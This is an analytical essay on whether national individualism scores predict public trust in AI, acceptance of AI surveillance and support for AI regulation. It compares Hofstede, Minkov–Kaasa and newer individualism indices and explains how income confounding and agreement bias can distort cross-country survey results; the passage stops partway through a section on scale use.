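# Whether national individualism predicts attitudes to AI and its regulation

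## The claim and the opposite predictions it allows

More people in Eastern than in Western countries think artificial intelligence (AI) is good for society, according to *How reactions to AI are shaped by cultural differences*, a summary of psychological research by the business school Esade. In an online survey reported in *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Chinese respondents accepted AI traffic cameras more readily than Europeans or Americans did. A common explanation is that views of AI follow from culture, with Western countries being individualist and many Asian countries collectivist. This may be right, but it is usually stated so loosely that it fits almost any result. Testing it requires a version that could turn out false.

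The answer matters for international rules. If culture sets attitudes, publics may disagree for a long time, and governments may struggle to agree on common rules. If income or politics sets them, attitudes may change as countries grow richer or change how they are governed. These explanations overlap somewhat because values also shift with economic development, a long-standing finding on which Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, build their study of AI attitudes. Publics already disagree about who should make the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international to national regulation, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. China and the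 United States are usually placed far apart on individualism, and Lundgren and Tallberg offer a political rather than cultural explanation, connecting both publics' reluctance about international regulation to their countries' position as the leading AI powers.

### The terms

Individualism is the degree to which a society or person puts personal autonomy before the claims of the group, and collectivism is its opposite. The best-known account comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, whom Pitlik and Rode (2016) quote at length in *Individualistic Values, Institutional Trust, and Interventionist Attitudes*. In individualist cultures, as Hofstede describes them, ties are loose and people look after themselves and their immediate family. In collectivist cultures, people belong from birth to close-knit groups that protect them in return for loyalty. Collectivism in this sense is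 different from having a large state or strong trade unions. Pitlik and Rode count Scandinavia as individualist despite its many organisations, because people there join them freely. Several rival individualism indices place countries on this scale, with higher scores for more individualist countries.

AI risk regulation means rules to prevent or limit harm from AI, from violations of privacy to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Three attitudes need separate tests:

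- Trust in AI is willingness to rely on AI systems and share information with them.
- Acceptance of AI surveillance is approval of the use of AI to watch people. Wang and colleagues measured it by asking whether respondents liked a system, wanted more like it, thought it should be illegal, and objected to having it in their own city.
- Support for regulation is agreement that AI needs rules. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7.

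Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, though the terms mean different things. They use "acceptance" only for willingness to use AI. The broader sense, approval of AI whether or not one uses it, suits surveillance better, because people don't choose to use traffic cameras. Support for regulation is also different from trust in whoever would make the rules. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, asked Americans separately whether AI should be "carefully managed" and whether the government should regulate it, and found more support for careful management.

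### The claim as an equation

For any one of the three attitudes, the cultural explanation amounts to this:

national attitude = a + b × individualism + c × controls

The national attitude is a country's average answer to a survey question, and individualism is its score on an index. The controls are other national features that might matter: income, regime type (how democratic or authoritarian the government is) and experience with AI (how much people use it, know about it and have been trained in it). The number a only sets the starting level. The claim is about b, the difference in attitude that goes with one more index point when the controls are equal. If b were 0.01 for support for regulation on the 1-to-7 scale, two countries 50 index points apart but alike in the controls would differ by half a point on average.

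Each of the three attitudes has its own value of b, and the signs may differ. Each value describes an association between national averages, which may not hold among individuals. Each also concerns only individualism. Uncertainty avoidance, the degree to which members of a culture feel threatened by unknown or ambiguous situations, is a separate dimension, so a finding about it does not change b.

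Every test of the claim uses four statistical ideas. One is correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. Height and weight correlate positively because taller people tend to weigh more, though many short people outweigh tall ones.

A standardised coefficient is the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a change of one standard deviation in a predictor. (A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.) Standardising makes it possible to compare predictors measured in different units. For example, a flat's rent depends on its size and its distance from the centre, but euros per square metre can't be compared directly with euros per kilometre. Raw units can also make an effect look smaller than it is. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025)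 collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the two months after its launch and matched users to Hofstede's country scores. The coefficient for individualism was only 0.006 for a negative rather than a neutral tweet, but it applies to a single index point, on a logarithmic scale. Over a gap of 50 points, it raises the odds of a negative rather than a neutral tweet by about 35 per cent.

A confounder is a third factor that influences both things being compared and so creates a misleading association between them. For example, children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling. Income could be a confounder here, if wealth makes countries more individualist and also changes what their people think of AI. Pitlik and Rode raise this worry about their own country averages. The remedy is to control for the confounder.

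A mediator, by contrast, lies on the path from cause to effect. Coffee late in the evening makes people tired the next day by keeping them awake. A study that compared only people who had slept equally long would find coffee harmless, because it would have removed the route by which coffee causes tiredness. In the model of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, perceived benefit is a mediator because values shape how much good people expect from AI, and that expectation shapes whether they want it used. Controlling for perceived benefit would therefore remove part of the effect of values.

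Statistics alone cannot distinguish confounders from mediators. Regime type is especially hard to classify, since Pitlik and Rode cite evidence that individualist values help democratic institutions develop. If so, part of regime type's effect on attitudes is an indirect effect of culture, and an estimate of b that controls for regime type will be too small.

### Two arguments about individualists

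The equation leaves open which sign b should have. For that the claim needs a reason why individualism would matter, and the literature offers several. The autonomy argument runs:

1. People in individualist countries set more store by running their own lives.
2. They therefore see AI as a threat.
3. People want rules for what threatens them.

So individualist countries should trust AI less, accept less surveillance and support regulation more.

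The first two steps come from cultural psychology. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an independent model of the self, in which a person stands apart from their surroundings and acts on them, from an interdependent one, in which a person is bound up with their surroundings and adjusts to them. When asked to imagine their ideal AI, European Americans cared more about controlling it, and Chinese respondents cared more about connecting with it. A review, *AI and culture* (Barnes, Zhang and Valenzuela, 2024), similarly suggests that individualists may be more prone to see AI as external and as infringing on their uniqueness, autonomy and privacy, while collectivists may see it as an extension of the self. Esade gives the example of a proud home baker who distrusts a bread machine.

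Wanting control over one's own AI doesn't necessarily mean wanting a law, and there is evidence against that second step. In a study of 3,524 American adults, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that more individualist people were more supportive of using AI. Based on that result, Rauchfleisch and colleagues expected individualist countries to welcome ChatGPT. They found the reverse, and suggested that individualists might see a threat to their autonomy, creativity or jobs. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and their analysis did not test it. Both findings can be true, because the first study compares Americans with each other on a scale about what society owes its members, while the second compares countries on Hofstede's index. Still, researchers have drawn opposite predictions from the word "individualism".

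The evidence partly supports the third step, from unease about AI to demand for regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation. But in the study by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, older and more conservative Americans expected less benefit from AI and were less keen on both its use and government regulation of it.

Those conservatives fit a rival argument, from distrust of the state:

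1. Individualists hold that people should look after themselves.
2. They therefore distrust the state and want it to interfere less.
3. Regulating AI is a form of state interference.

People in individualist countries should then support regulation less and dislike surveillance, at least by the state. The argument gives little reason to expect low trust in AI itself, unless people see AI as a tool of the state.

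Some researchers build the second step into the definition of individualism. The scale that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used, for example, includes a preference for minimal government. Pitlik and Rode tested the step with survey data from 1990 to 2013. They divided individualism into self-determination, the belief that one controls one's life and that hard work pays, and self-direction, the wish to teach children independence and not obedience. Across country averages, both correlated with less support for government intervention (−0.33 and −0.25, respectively). Among individuals, people high in self-determination scored a third of a standard deviation lower on support for intervention, while people high in self-direction scored only a twentieth lower. The evidence is therefore weaker for self-direction, even though it is closer to personal autonomy and so to the definition above. The questions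 about intervention also concerned welfare, state ownership and competition, and someone who opposes state-owned steelworks can still want strict limits on facial recognition.

Distrust of the state is the weakest part of the argument. Countries where more people valued self-direction trusted state institutions slightly more (a correlation of 0.19). Distrust can also increase support for regulation. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) found that distrustful people want more government control of the economy even when they think the government is corrupt, because they fear unrestrained business more. The argument is stronger if it relies only on the view that the state should do less. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no association between support for AI regulation and either political ideology or trust in government, which challenges even this version.

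### Two arguments about collectivists

Individualism and collectivism are ends of one scale, so an argument about collectivists is also an argument about b. If collectivist countries want fewer rules, b is positive. The argument from institutional trust predicts exactly that:

1. Collectivists trust their country's institutions more.
2. That trust carries over to the AI those institutions build or run.
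3. People who trust whoever is in charge see less need for rules.

Collectivist countries should come out higher on trust in AI and acceptance of surveillance, and lower on support for regulation.

The first step is doubtful as a general rule. In Pitlik and Rode's data, confidence in the state was high in Western Europe and North America and low in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. The second step has better support, since Biały and colleagues report that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI systems. But Flanders and Nungsari describe an opposite effect, where people welcome AI because they distrust the officials it might replace, so high trust in AI does not prove high trust in institutions.

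The third step depends on which institution people trust. In Pitlik and Rode's data, people who had confidence in major companies wanted less intervention, while those who had confidence in the state wanted more. For AI, trust is a reason to oppose regulation if people trust the developer, but a reason to support it if they trust the regulator. A survey that measures only trust in "institutions" cannot separate these two kinds of trust.

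The last argument appeals to the common good:

1. Collectivists put the group's claims before their own.
2. They accept limits on their freedom when the group is in danger.
3. AI is such a danger, and rules protect the group from it.

People in collectivist countries should then want more regulation and tolerate surveillance that keeps others safe. It does not follow directly that they would trust AI more.

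The evidence comes mostly from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Social Motivation to Comply with COVID-19 Guidelines in Daily Life* (2022) links South Koreans' readiness to wear masks to a sense of "we-ness". *Collectivism, individualism and COVID-19 prevention* (2022) cites studies in which more collectivist individuals gave preventive measures more support. *Beyond the surface* (2023) cites an analysis in which a group's collectivism predicted whether its members wore masks, but the article itself is about confounders that may explain such links. These findings are weak evidence about AI regulation, because a mask rule restricts the person who obeys it, whereas most AI rules restrict companies, so supporting them takes little self-sacrifice. The argument also depends on collectivists seeing AI as dangerous, and the psychological research behind the autonomy argument suggests that they see it as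 less of a threat than individualists do.

### What would tell the arguments apart

All four arguments predict a negative b for attitudes to surveillance. The autonomy and institutional-trust arguments also predict a negative b for trust in AI, and the other two predict little. A negative b for either attitude would support the cultural explanation in general without showing which argument is right.

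For regulation, the autonomy and institutional-trust arguments predict a positive b, while the state-distrust and common-good arguments predict a negative one. Either sign would therefore fit two of the arguments, and a b near zero could mean that culture is irrelevant or that opposite effects cancel out. A single b may also average over dissimilar cases. In data on 40,960 people in 24 countries, Flanders and Nungsari found that liberal views on personal choice related differently to opinions of AI in different groups of countries.

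A test of the claim therefore has to examine the steps between individualism and attitudes as well as the sign of b. These steps are mediators, so a study should first estimate b without them and then check whether each one links individualism to attitudes as its argument predicts.

| Argument | Sign of b for regulation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Positive | Individualist publics see AI as more of a threat, and those who feel threatened want rules | Individualist publics welcome AI, or fear it without wanting rules |
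| Distrust of the state | Negative | Individualist publics reject government rules for AI but accept other safeguards | Views on the role of the state do not predict support for AI rules |
| Institutional trust | Positive | Collectivist publics trust AI developers more and so see less need for rules | Collectivist publics trust institutions no more than others, or trust in them raises demand for rules |
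| Common good | Negative | Collectivist publics see AI as a danger to society and accept limits to contain it | Collectivist publics see little danger in AI, or want no more rules than others when they do |

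## Choosing a measure of individualism

The value of b depends on the individualism scores used, and the best-known scores, Hofstede's, have changed. *Is individualism-collectivism associated with self-control?* (Li, Vazsonyi and Dou, 2018) cites scores of 91 for the United States and 20 for China from the website of Hofstede Insights, a consultancy that sells training based on Hofstede's work. The firm, now called The Culture Factor, replaced its individualism scores in October 2023. Its website now gives 60 for the United States and 43 for China, which narrows the gap from 71 points to 17. Two researchers who cite "Hofstede's scores" may therefore be using different data.

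### How the indices are built

Hofstede's original index comes from surveys of IBM employees between 1967 and 1973. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) reproduces the questions, which are all about what people want from a job. The index counts time for personal life, freedom in how to do the work and challenging tasks as individualist goals, and training, good physical conditions and full use of one's skills as collectivist ones. Hofstede published scores for 40 countries in 1980 and later added ten more, some with as few as 56 respondents. Replications and experts' estimates eventually brought the total to 76 countries and regions.

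From 1988 on, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and his collaborators asked people, mostly schoolteachers and students, to rate dozens of values as guiding principles in their lives. By 2006 he had data from more than 70 countries. One of his dimensions for comparing cultures runs from embeddedness, which emphasizes tradition, order and solidarity with the group, to autonomy, which emphasizes following one's own ideas and pleasures.

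GLOBE, an international research project on leadership and culture, surveyed middle managers in the mid-1990s and measured two kinds of collectivism. Institutional collectivism is how far organisations and society reward sharing and collective action, and in-group collectivism is pride in and loyalty to one's family or employer. The managers described both how things are in their society and how they should be, so each country has four scores. The World Database of Happiness's *Individualism in nations* lists GLOBE's scores for 60 nations.

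Michael Minkov, a former collaborator of Hofstede, produced the revised Hofstede scores from a 2015 survey of more than 55,000 people in 56 countries. The advertising company MediaCom paid for the survey, and the samples matched each population on basic demographics. *A revision of Hofstede’s individualism-collectivism dimension* (Minkov, Dutt and colleagues, 2017) calculates the new index from seven items, each with an individualist, a collectivist and a middle answer. Individualist answers include letting people break useless laws, rarely observing religious rules, not wanting to be a boss and arriving on time.

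Minkov and Anneli Kaasa then added 47 countries from the World Values Survey, which has questioned representative national samples since 1981. They used only three items, which asked whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified. The resulting Minkov–Kaasa index covers 102 countries, and fewer than half of its scores come from World Values Survey items. The Culture Factor publishes the index on a scale from 0 to 100 and adds 15 countries from smaller studies and experts' estimates. The "revised Hofstede scores" and the "Minkov–Kaasa index" are therefore nearly identical. Hofstede never accepted the revised scores, and his son Gert Jan wants them kept apart from his father's name. The family's website still carries the original scores.

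The Global Collectivism Index, which Brett Pelham and colleagues published in 2022, relies more on how people live than on what they say they value. It combines indicators such as fertility, living arrangements, marital stability and religiosity, and covers 188 countries.

The newest index is by Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2025), in *Individualism–Collectivism*. It covers 102 countries and territories with about 88 per cent of the world's population, and draws on the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The paper's *Online Supplementary Materials* list six components:

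- raising children to be independent and imaginative, not obedient and religious
- giving less weight to religion and to duties towards parents
- rejecting privileges for men, for native-born workers and for heterosexual parents
- trusting strangers and foreigners about as much as family and neighbours
- accepting immigrants, homosexuals and people of other races as neighbours
- tolerating choices such as divorce, abortion, euthanasia and casual sex

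Ten of the 102 countries had no data in the latest survey round, so the researchers predicted their values from the round before.

### How the scores compare

The original scores below come from Alvarez and Duarte (2024), *National Differences in Individualism-Collectivism*. The revised scores come from The Culture Factor's *Country Comparison tool*, except the American score, which comes from Komisarof and Akaliyski. The revised column omits the United Kingdom. The newest scores come from a map in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Individualism*.

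| Country | Original Hofstede | Revised Hofstede (Minkov–Kaasa) | Akaliyski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 60 | 62 |
| United Kingdom | 89 | – | 69 |
| Italy | 76 | 53 | 56 |
| Germany | 67 | 79 | 68 |
| South Africa | 65 | 23 | 48 |
| India | 48 | 24 | 39 |
| Japan | 46 | 62 | 60 |
| Brazil | 38 | 36 | 52 |
| Nigeria | 30 | 0 | 32 |
| China | 20 | 43 | 49 |
| South Korea | 18 | 58 | 48 |

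The revision greatly changes the order of the ten countries with both scores. The United States falls from first to third, behind Germany and Japan. Japan rises from sixth to second, China from ninth to sixth and South Korea from last to fourth. South Africa and India drop to just above Nigeria. Komisarof and Akaliyski describe the new map as running from north to south, with north-western Europe at the individualist end and Africa, the Middle East and South Asia at the collectivist end. The familiar contrast between an individualist West and a collectivist East largely disappears, at least for East Asia.

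Suppose again that b is 0.01 on a 7-point scale of support for AI regulation. The original individualism scores would then predict support 0.45 points higher among Americans than among the Japanese, while the revised scores would predict support 0.02 points lower. If Americans and the Japanese do differ in their views of AI, individualism as the newer indices measure it cannot be the reason.

The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* give two possible reasons for the fall in the American score. Inequality has grown in the United States compared with countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands, and the IBM sample was mostly white, while the 2015 sample matched the census. Neither reason takes into account that the two surveys used different questions, which is probably just as important.

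Scores for individual countries deserve caution. LibreTexts' *Hofstedes dimensions of culture theory* reproduces an older table of 50 countries and three regions that includes Nigeria in West Africa, so Nigeria's separate score of 30 is a later addition. The Culture Factor warns that its South African scores reflect the white population, but that description fits the old score of 65 better than the new score of 23. Its commentary on India still calls the country's score "intermediate", which fits the old score of 48 but not the new score of 24.

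The size of a point also differs between indices. Scores on the Institute for Futures Studies' map run only from 27 for Myanmar to 76 for Sweden, so the 13 points between the United States and China are about a quarter of the range. On the original index, the gap was more than four fifths of the range. Comparing results across indices therefore requires standardised coefficients.

### How far the indices agree with one another and with income

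The supplement by Akaliyski and colleagues compares five measures of individualism in the 37 countries that have all the scores: Hofstede's, Minkov's, one from GLOBE, Schwartz's autonomy–embeddedness and a combination of indices from the World Values Survey. All five clearly measure something related, but Hofstede's original index correlates least with the rest. Its correlations with the other four range from 0.70 to 0.79, while theirs with one another range from 0.81 to 0.92. Across 58 countries, the newest index correlates at 0.87 with the Global Collectivism Index (reversed, so that higher means more individualist), compared with 0.73 for Hofstede's original.

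Two indices can correlate highly across many countries and still disagree seriously about a few. The original and revised scores correlate at 0.75 in the 58 countries that Komisarof and Akaliyski compare, but at only 0.33 among the ten countries in the table. The revised and newest scores correlate at 0.91 among the same ten. Akaliyski and colleagues find that Hofstede's scores overstate individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia, the countries people most often compare when discussing culture and AI. The choice of index therefore matters most in studies of countries such as the United States, Britain, China, Japan and South Korea.

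Richer countries tend to score higher on every individualism index for which Akaliyski and colleagues or Komisarof and Akaliyski report figures. Across 57 countries, income per head correlates at 0.62 with Hofstede's original index and at 0.80 with the newest one. The correlation depends on which countries are included, and for the newest index it is 0.69 across 93 countries. Minkov and Kaasa found a correlation of at least 0.70 for their own index.

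Medical Xpress' *Individualistic practices and values increasing around the world* (2017) reports that psychologists also found the link over time, with economic and social development an especially strong predictor of rising individualism within a country. Income could therefore well be a confounder whichever index a researcher picks.

The more strongly individualism correlates with income, the harder it is for a study to separate their effects. If income is the only control, a correlation of r between the two multiplies the standard error of b (a measure of its uncertainty) by 1/√(1 − r²). This factor is 1.27 for r = 0.62 and 1.67 for r = 0.80. At r = 0.80, 57 countries give an estimate about as precise as 21 countries would if individualism and income were unrelated.

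Adding more controls makes this worse. In a regression on obesity rates in 35 countries, with eight controls including income, schooling and quality of government, the factor was about 2.9 for Minkov's index and below 2.5 for the other six measures.

Researchers usually count strong correlations with national outcomes as evidence that an index is valid. Komisarof and Akaliyski credit Minkov's index with closer links than Hofstede's to the rule of law and political freedom, which Hofstede and Minkov both expected to accompany individualism. The newest index correlates at 0.74 with a measure of liberal democracy, against 0.61 for Hofstede's original. But a study of AI attitudes has to separate individualism from wealth and democracy, which is harder with an index that correlates strongly with both. Although Hofstede's index is easier to separate from income, this is no reason to prefer it,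 because it is partly the result of noisier measurement.

### Criticisms and replies

The most common complaint about the original index is that it is old. Hofstede replied that cultures change in parallel, and that if every country becomes more individualist by the same proportion, the old scores still rank them correctly. The evidence on development makes this doubtful, because countries have grown richer at very different speeds. South Korea's rise from 18 to 58 is what one would expect if fast growth had changed its culture, but it isn't proof, because Minkov also changed the questions.

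A second weakness is the sample of IBM employees, who were mostly educated and middle class. Komisarof and Akaliyski point out that a middle-class French person was close to the national average, while a middle-class Indian belonged to roughly the top 5 per cent. The usual defence is that people with the same employer and similar jobs are easier to compare across countries, because fewer other things differ between them, but this does not help predict what the Indian public thinks of facial recognition. The GLOBE scores, from middle managers, and Schwartz's, mostly from teachers and students, share the problem to some extent.

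Both Hofstede's index and Minkov's use some questions that have no obvious link to individualism. Hofstede's counts wanting training or good ventilation as collectivist. Some of its rankings also seem odd, with India above Greece and Argentina, and Hungary near the top of Europe. Minkov's ranking removes these oddities, but he uses punctuality as a sign of respect for people outside one's own group, and he and his colleagues conceded that this part of the measure was "not strongly convincing". He also counts wanting fame as collectivist, though it could easily be called individualist. His scores combine two surveys, which affects the ranking. The Netherlands comes first in the 2015 data, but Sweden would come first if all the scores came from the World Values Survey.

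The American score depends on how individualism is defined. Minkov and colleagues cite the country's weak welfare state as a sign that it is less individualist than people assume. They argue that people depend less on their relatives where the state treats everyone alike. Many American conservatives would say instead that a small welfare state expresses self-reliance. Both views are coherent, but they suit different arguments about AI. The argument from distrust of the state concerns people who want government to do less, and an index that ranks Sweden and the Netherlands at the top does not measure that.

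Critics also object to putting several traits on one axis, because a person can be devoted to their family, relaxed about divorce and fond of strict laws. Defenders reply that the traits do go together among countries, if not among people. In data from 92 countries, one underlying dimension accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in the six components of the newest index. That is good evidence for using one number to describe a country, but it does not show that all six components affect attitudes to AI. Any effect may come from just one of them. The result also does not carry over to individuals, who are measured with a different kind of scale. When Minkov and colleagues analysed their national items among Americans, they found four separate dimensions, none of which matched the national ones.

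National averages also conceal large differences within countries. The Culture Factor gives Italy a middling score of 53 but describes the north and centre as individualist and the south as more collectivist. Li and colleagues expect similar differences between rich and poor regions in other countries. Young, educated and urban people also tend to hold more individualist values than older, less educated and rural people. This matters for AI research because online surveys often reach more of the first group.

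Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* acknowledges this variation, calling his world maps rough "climate maps". He argued that a score describes the society people grow up in, whatever their personalities. That argument is reasonable for a claim about national averages, provided the AI survey represents the same population as the index.

Much of the case against the original scores comes from people who built the alternatives. Akaliyski is the lead author of the newest index, and Minkov, a close collaborator of his, is a co-author. But the finding about Japan does not depend on their work. Japan is only slightly more collectivist than the United States in GLOBE's data, level with it in the Global Collectivism Index, and slightly ahead of it on autonomy in Schwartz's data. Even on Hofstede's original index, Japan was just above the median for individualism. Komisarof, an American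 who has lived in Japan for 27 years, still thinks Japan is clearly more collectivist than the United States, a disagreement he and Akaliyski acknowledge in their joint article.

More surveys can't settle which individualism score is true. Hofstede told students that cultural dimensions don't exist, and that researchers should keep them only as long as they help to explain behaviour. In practice, researchers can choose the index that measures the trait their argument about AI relies on.

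### Which index suits which test

For a general test across many countries, the index by Akaliyski and colleagues is the best starting point because its data are recent and come from representative samples, and its questions are largely the same everywhere. The Minkov–Kaasa index is a useful second choice. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) used it in *Democracy and AI Acceptance* to check their results on democracy. Hofstede's original index is still in use, but it is worth including only to repeat or compare with earlier work. In *The association between national culture and AI readiness*, Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.55 between individualism in the 2015 file of Hofstede's scores and how prepared 61 governments are to use AI, without controlling for income.

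The choice of measure needs particular care when studying support for regulation, because the seven-item scale used for Minkov's 55 original countries includes an item on whether people should follow all laws strictly or may break useless ones. People who want strict rules in general may well want them for AI too, so a negative b could reflect only that general preference. The newest index has no such item, so it is the safer choice. Its component on trusting different groups could also overlap with trust in AI. That component measures how evenly people spread their trust rather than how much they have, but a careful study would also calculate the index without it.

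The four arguments about individualists and collectivists call for narrower measures:

- **Autonomy:** Schwartz's autonomy–embeddedness dimension or the child-rearing component of the newest index comes closest to the idea of running one's own life. Attitudes to casual sex and immigrant neighbours are further away from it.
- **Distrust of the state:** No individualism index is a good substitute for asking people directly what they think government should do.
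- **Institutional trust:** The indices don't measure confidence in companies or governments, so this too needs its own survey question.
- **Common good:** GLOBE's institutional collectivism fits best in principle, but it describes what managers thought in the 1990s.

The Global Collectivism Index is a useful check on the other indices. Most of those are based on opinion surveys, as are measures of attitudes to AI, so a national habit of agreeing with survey questions, for example, could affect both. Figures on fertility or households don't have that problem. But they are likely to depend heavily on income, and they are only distantly related to the personal value that the autonomy argument is about.

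Researchers should choose the index before they look at the results. Testing six indices at the usual 5 per cent threshold would give a 26 per cent chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent. The indices overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still above 5 per cent. A researcher who then reports only the index that gave a significant result may be reporting a false positive. The temptation to do this is greatest in small comparisons, where the original scores make individualism look like a plausible reason for almost any difference between Americans and East Asians.

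In a good plan, ideally registered publicly in advance, researchers name one main index, give their reason for choosing it, and list the others as checks whose results they will report regardless of the outcome. They also specify which countries they will include. Kiss and Rosa-García warn that the countries missing from the Minkov–Kaasa index are not a random selection, so switching indices can change the result simply by changing the sample. Comparisons between indices should use only countries with scores on all of them.

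Finally, the plan should record the version of the scores and the date of download, because a technical error put an older version back on The Culture Factor's website in the first week of March 2025.

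## Choosing survey questions that can be compared across countries

The national attitude in the equation comes from a survey question, and if that question is badly chosen, b can have little to do with opinions of AI. Researchers may ask about the wrong attitude, or ask about the right one but get answers that mean different things in different countries.

### Naming the attitude exactly

A person can be nervous about AI, use it daily, want strict rules for it and doubt that the government could write them. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 54 per cent were wary of trusting AI, but 72 per cent accepted its use and 70 per cent thought regulation necessary.

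Countries also rank differently from one question to the next. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports national surveys from 25 countries. In Australia, 49 per cent of people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but 65 per cent trusted their own country to regulate it. Japan was lower on both, at 28 and 41 per cent. Across all 25 countries, the two measures correlate at −0.51, so one explains only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Neither question measures whether people want more rules. In India, 89 per cent trusted their country to regulate AI, the highest share in the survey, but they may want strict rules or be satisfied with having few.

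Flanders and Nungsari point out that "acceptance" of AI can mean using it, approving of it, or handing decisions over to it. Their own data come from a question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity, which is closest to approval. They also cite research showing that positive and negative views of AI can coexist, so people who lack enthusiasm for AI aren't necessarily worried about it.

Some studies do not measure attitudes. Komatsu and colleagues, for example, used an index of how ready governments are to use AI in public services. The index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, combines 40 indicators covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Individualism and readiness had a correlation of 0.55 across 61 countries. In a regression that also included Hofstede's five other dimensions, the standardised coefficient for individualism was 0.44. The regression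 did not control for income, education or digital infrastructure, all of which could be confounders.

Even with those controls, the result would be about what governments can do, and public opinion may be quite different. Japan ranks twelfth on the readiness index, yet Komatsu and colleagues cite a finding that 70 per cent of Japanese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI. Their study is therefore not evidence that individualist publics trust AI more or want fewer rules.

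### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. This tendency, called acquiescence or agreement bias, matters here because it is generally stronger in collectivist countries. In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues review several studies that found this, including an analysis of seven international surveys that each covered at least 34 countries. They suggest that people who value harmony may find it safer to agree, and that the statement itself may sway people who are more open to influence.

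*Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys* (Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues, 2009) also found less agreement bias in more individualist countries and in richer ones. Controlling for income would therefore probably remove some of the distortion, but there is no reason to expect it to remove all of it.

The pattern has exceptions, including countries often used in East-West comparisons. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) describes a study of 26 countries in which Japan had the lowest agreement bias and China had a medium level. Agreement bias was higher in southern Europe and most of Latin America than in northern and western Europe. *Vicarious experiences of touch (mirror touch) in a Chinese sample* compared Chinese and Western scores on several psychological questionnaires and found no general tendency for the Chinese scores to be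 higher. Agreement bias is therefore a poor explanation for a difference between China and the United States, but a better one for a trend across dozens of countries.

Contradictory answers can be a sign of agreement bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. In *The way we remember and report*, participants from sub-Saharan Africa scored higher than Western Europeans on every part of a questionnaire about cultural orientation, including a part that measures individualism. Agreement bias is one likely reason. It might also be present if unusually many people in a country agree both that AI brings great benefits and that it is dangerous, although mixed feelings could produce the same answers.

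Van Dijk and colleagues measured the bias by comparing positively and negatively worded statements on the same topic:

bias = ½ × [(agree − disagree) on positive statements + (agree − disagree) on negative statements]

"Agree" and "disagree" are shares of a person's answers, so the result runs from −1 to 1. Someone who agrees with the positive statements and disagrees with the negative ones scores zero. The average score in 16 countries was 0.07 for statements about the role of government and 0.20 for statements about social inequality.

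Agreement bias could be large in surveys about AI. YouGov, a polling company, reports the argument that agree/disagree questions inflate support most among people who know little about a subject or have no firm opinion. In the surveys reported by Poushter and colleagues, 49 per cent of Kenyans and 35 per cent of Indians had heard nothing at all about AI, compared with 4 per cent of Germans.

### A false effect of culture, worked through

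Suppose that 60 per cent of people in both Country A and Country B want rules for AI and 40 per cent do not. Country A scores 70 on individualism and Country B scores 30. In Country B, agreement bias raises the share of people who agree with any statement by 10 percentage points, but it has no effect in Country A.

| | Country A | Country B | Apparent b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True support for rules | 60% | 60% | 0 |
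| Agree that "AI needs rules" | 60% | 70% | −0.25 |
| Disagree that "AI does not need rules" | 60% | 50% | +0.25 |
| Average of the last two rows | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The value of b is the difference in support between the countries divided by the 40-point difference in their index scores. Although the two publics do not differ, a researcher who used only the first statement would conclude that collectivists want more regulation, as the common-good argument predicts, and one who used only the second would find support for the autonomy argument.

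Adding countries does not help if the bias rises steadily as individualism falls. Suppose true support for rules is unrelated to individualism across 50 countries, with a standard deviation of 6 points for support and 12 points for individualism. The same rate of bias would give a standardised coefficient of about −0.45 for the first statement. This coefficient would be highly statistically significant and as strong as the one Komatsu and colleagues found for readiness.

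A 10-point difference is large: on Van Dijk and colleagues' measure it corresponds to 0.20, as high as their average for social inequality and nearly three times their average for the role of government. But a bias half that size would still give a coefficient of about −0.24.

Agreement bias is at least as great a danger for questions about trust and surveillance. It also raises the share of people who agree that they trust AI or approve of AI cameras, so it pushes b downwards for those attitudes too, which is the direction the cultural explanation predicts. A survey containing only favourable statements could therefore appear to confirm the cultural explanation even if culture had no effect on opinions.

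### Extreme answers, middle answers and local standards

People also differ in how they use a scale. Suppose that in two countries 70 per cent of people favour AI rules and 30 per cent oppose them. If people in the first country answer 6 or 2 on a 7-point scale, their average is 4.8. If people in the second answer 7 or 1, it is 5.2. The averages differ by 0.4 points even though the same share of people favours the rules in both countries.

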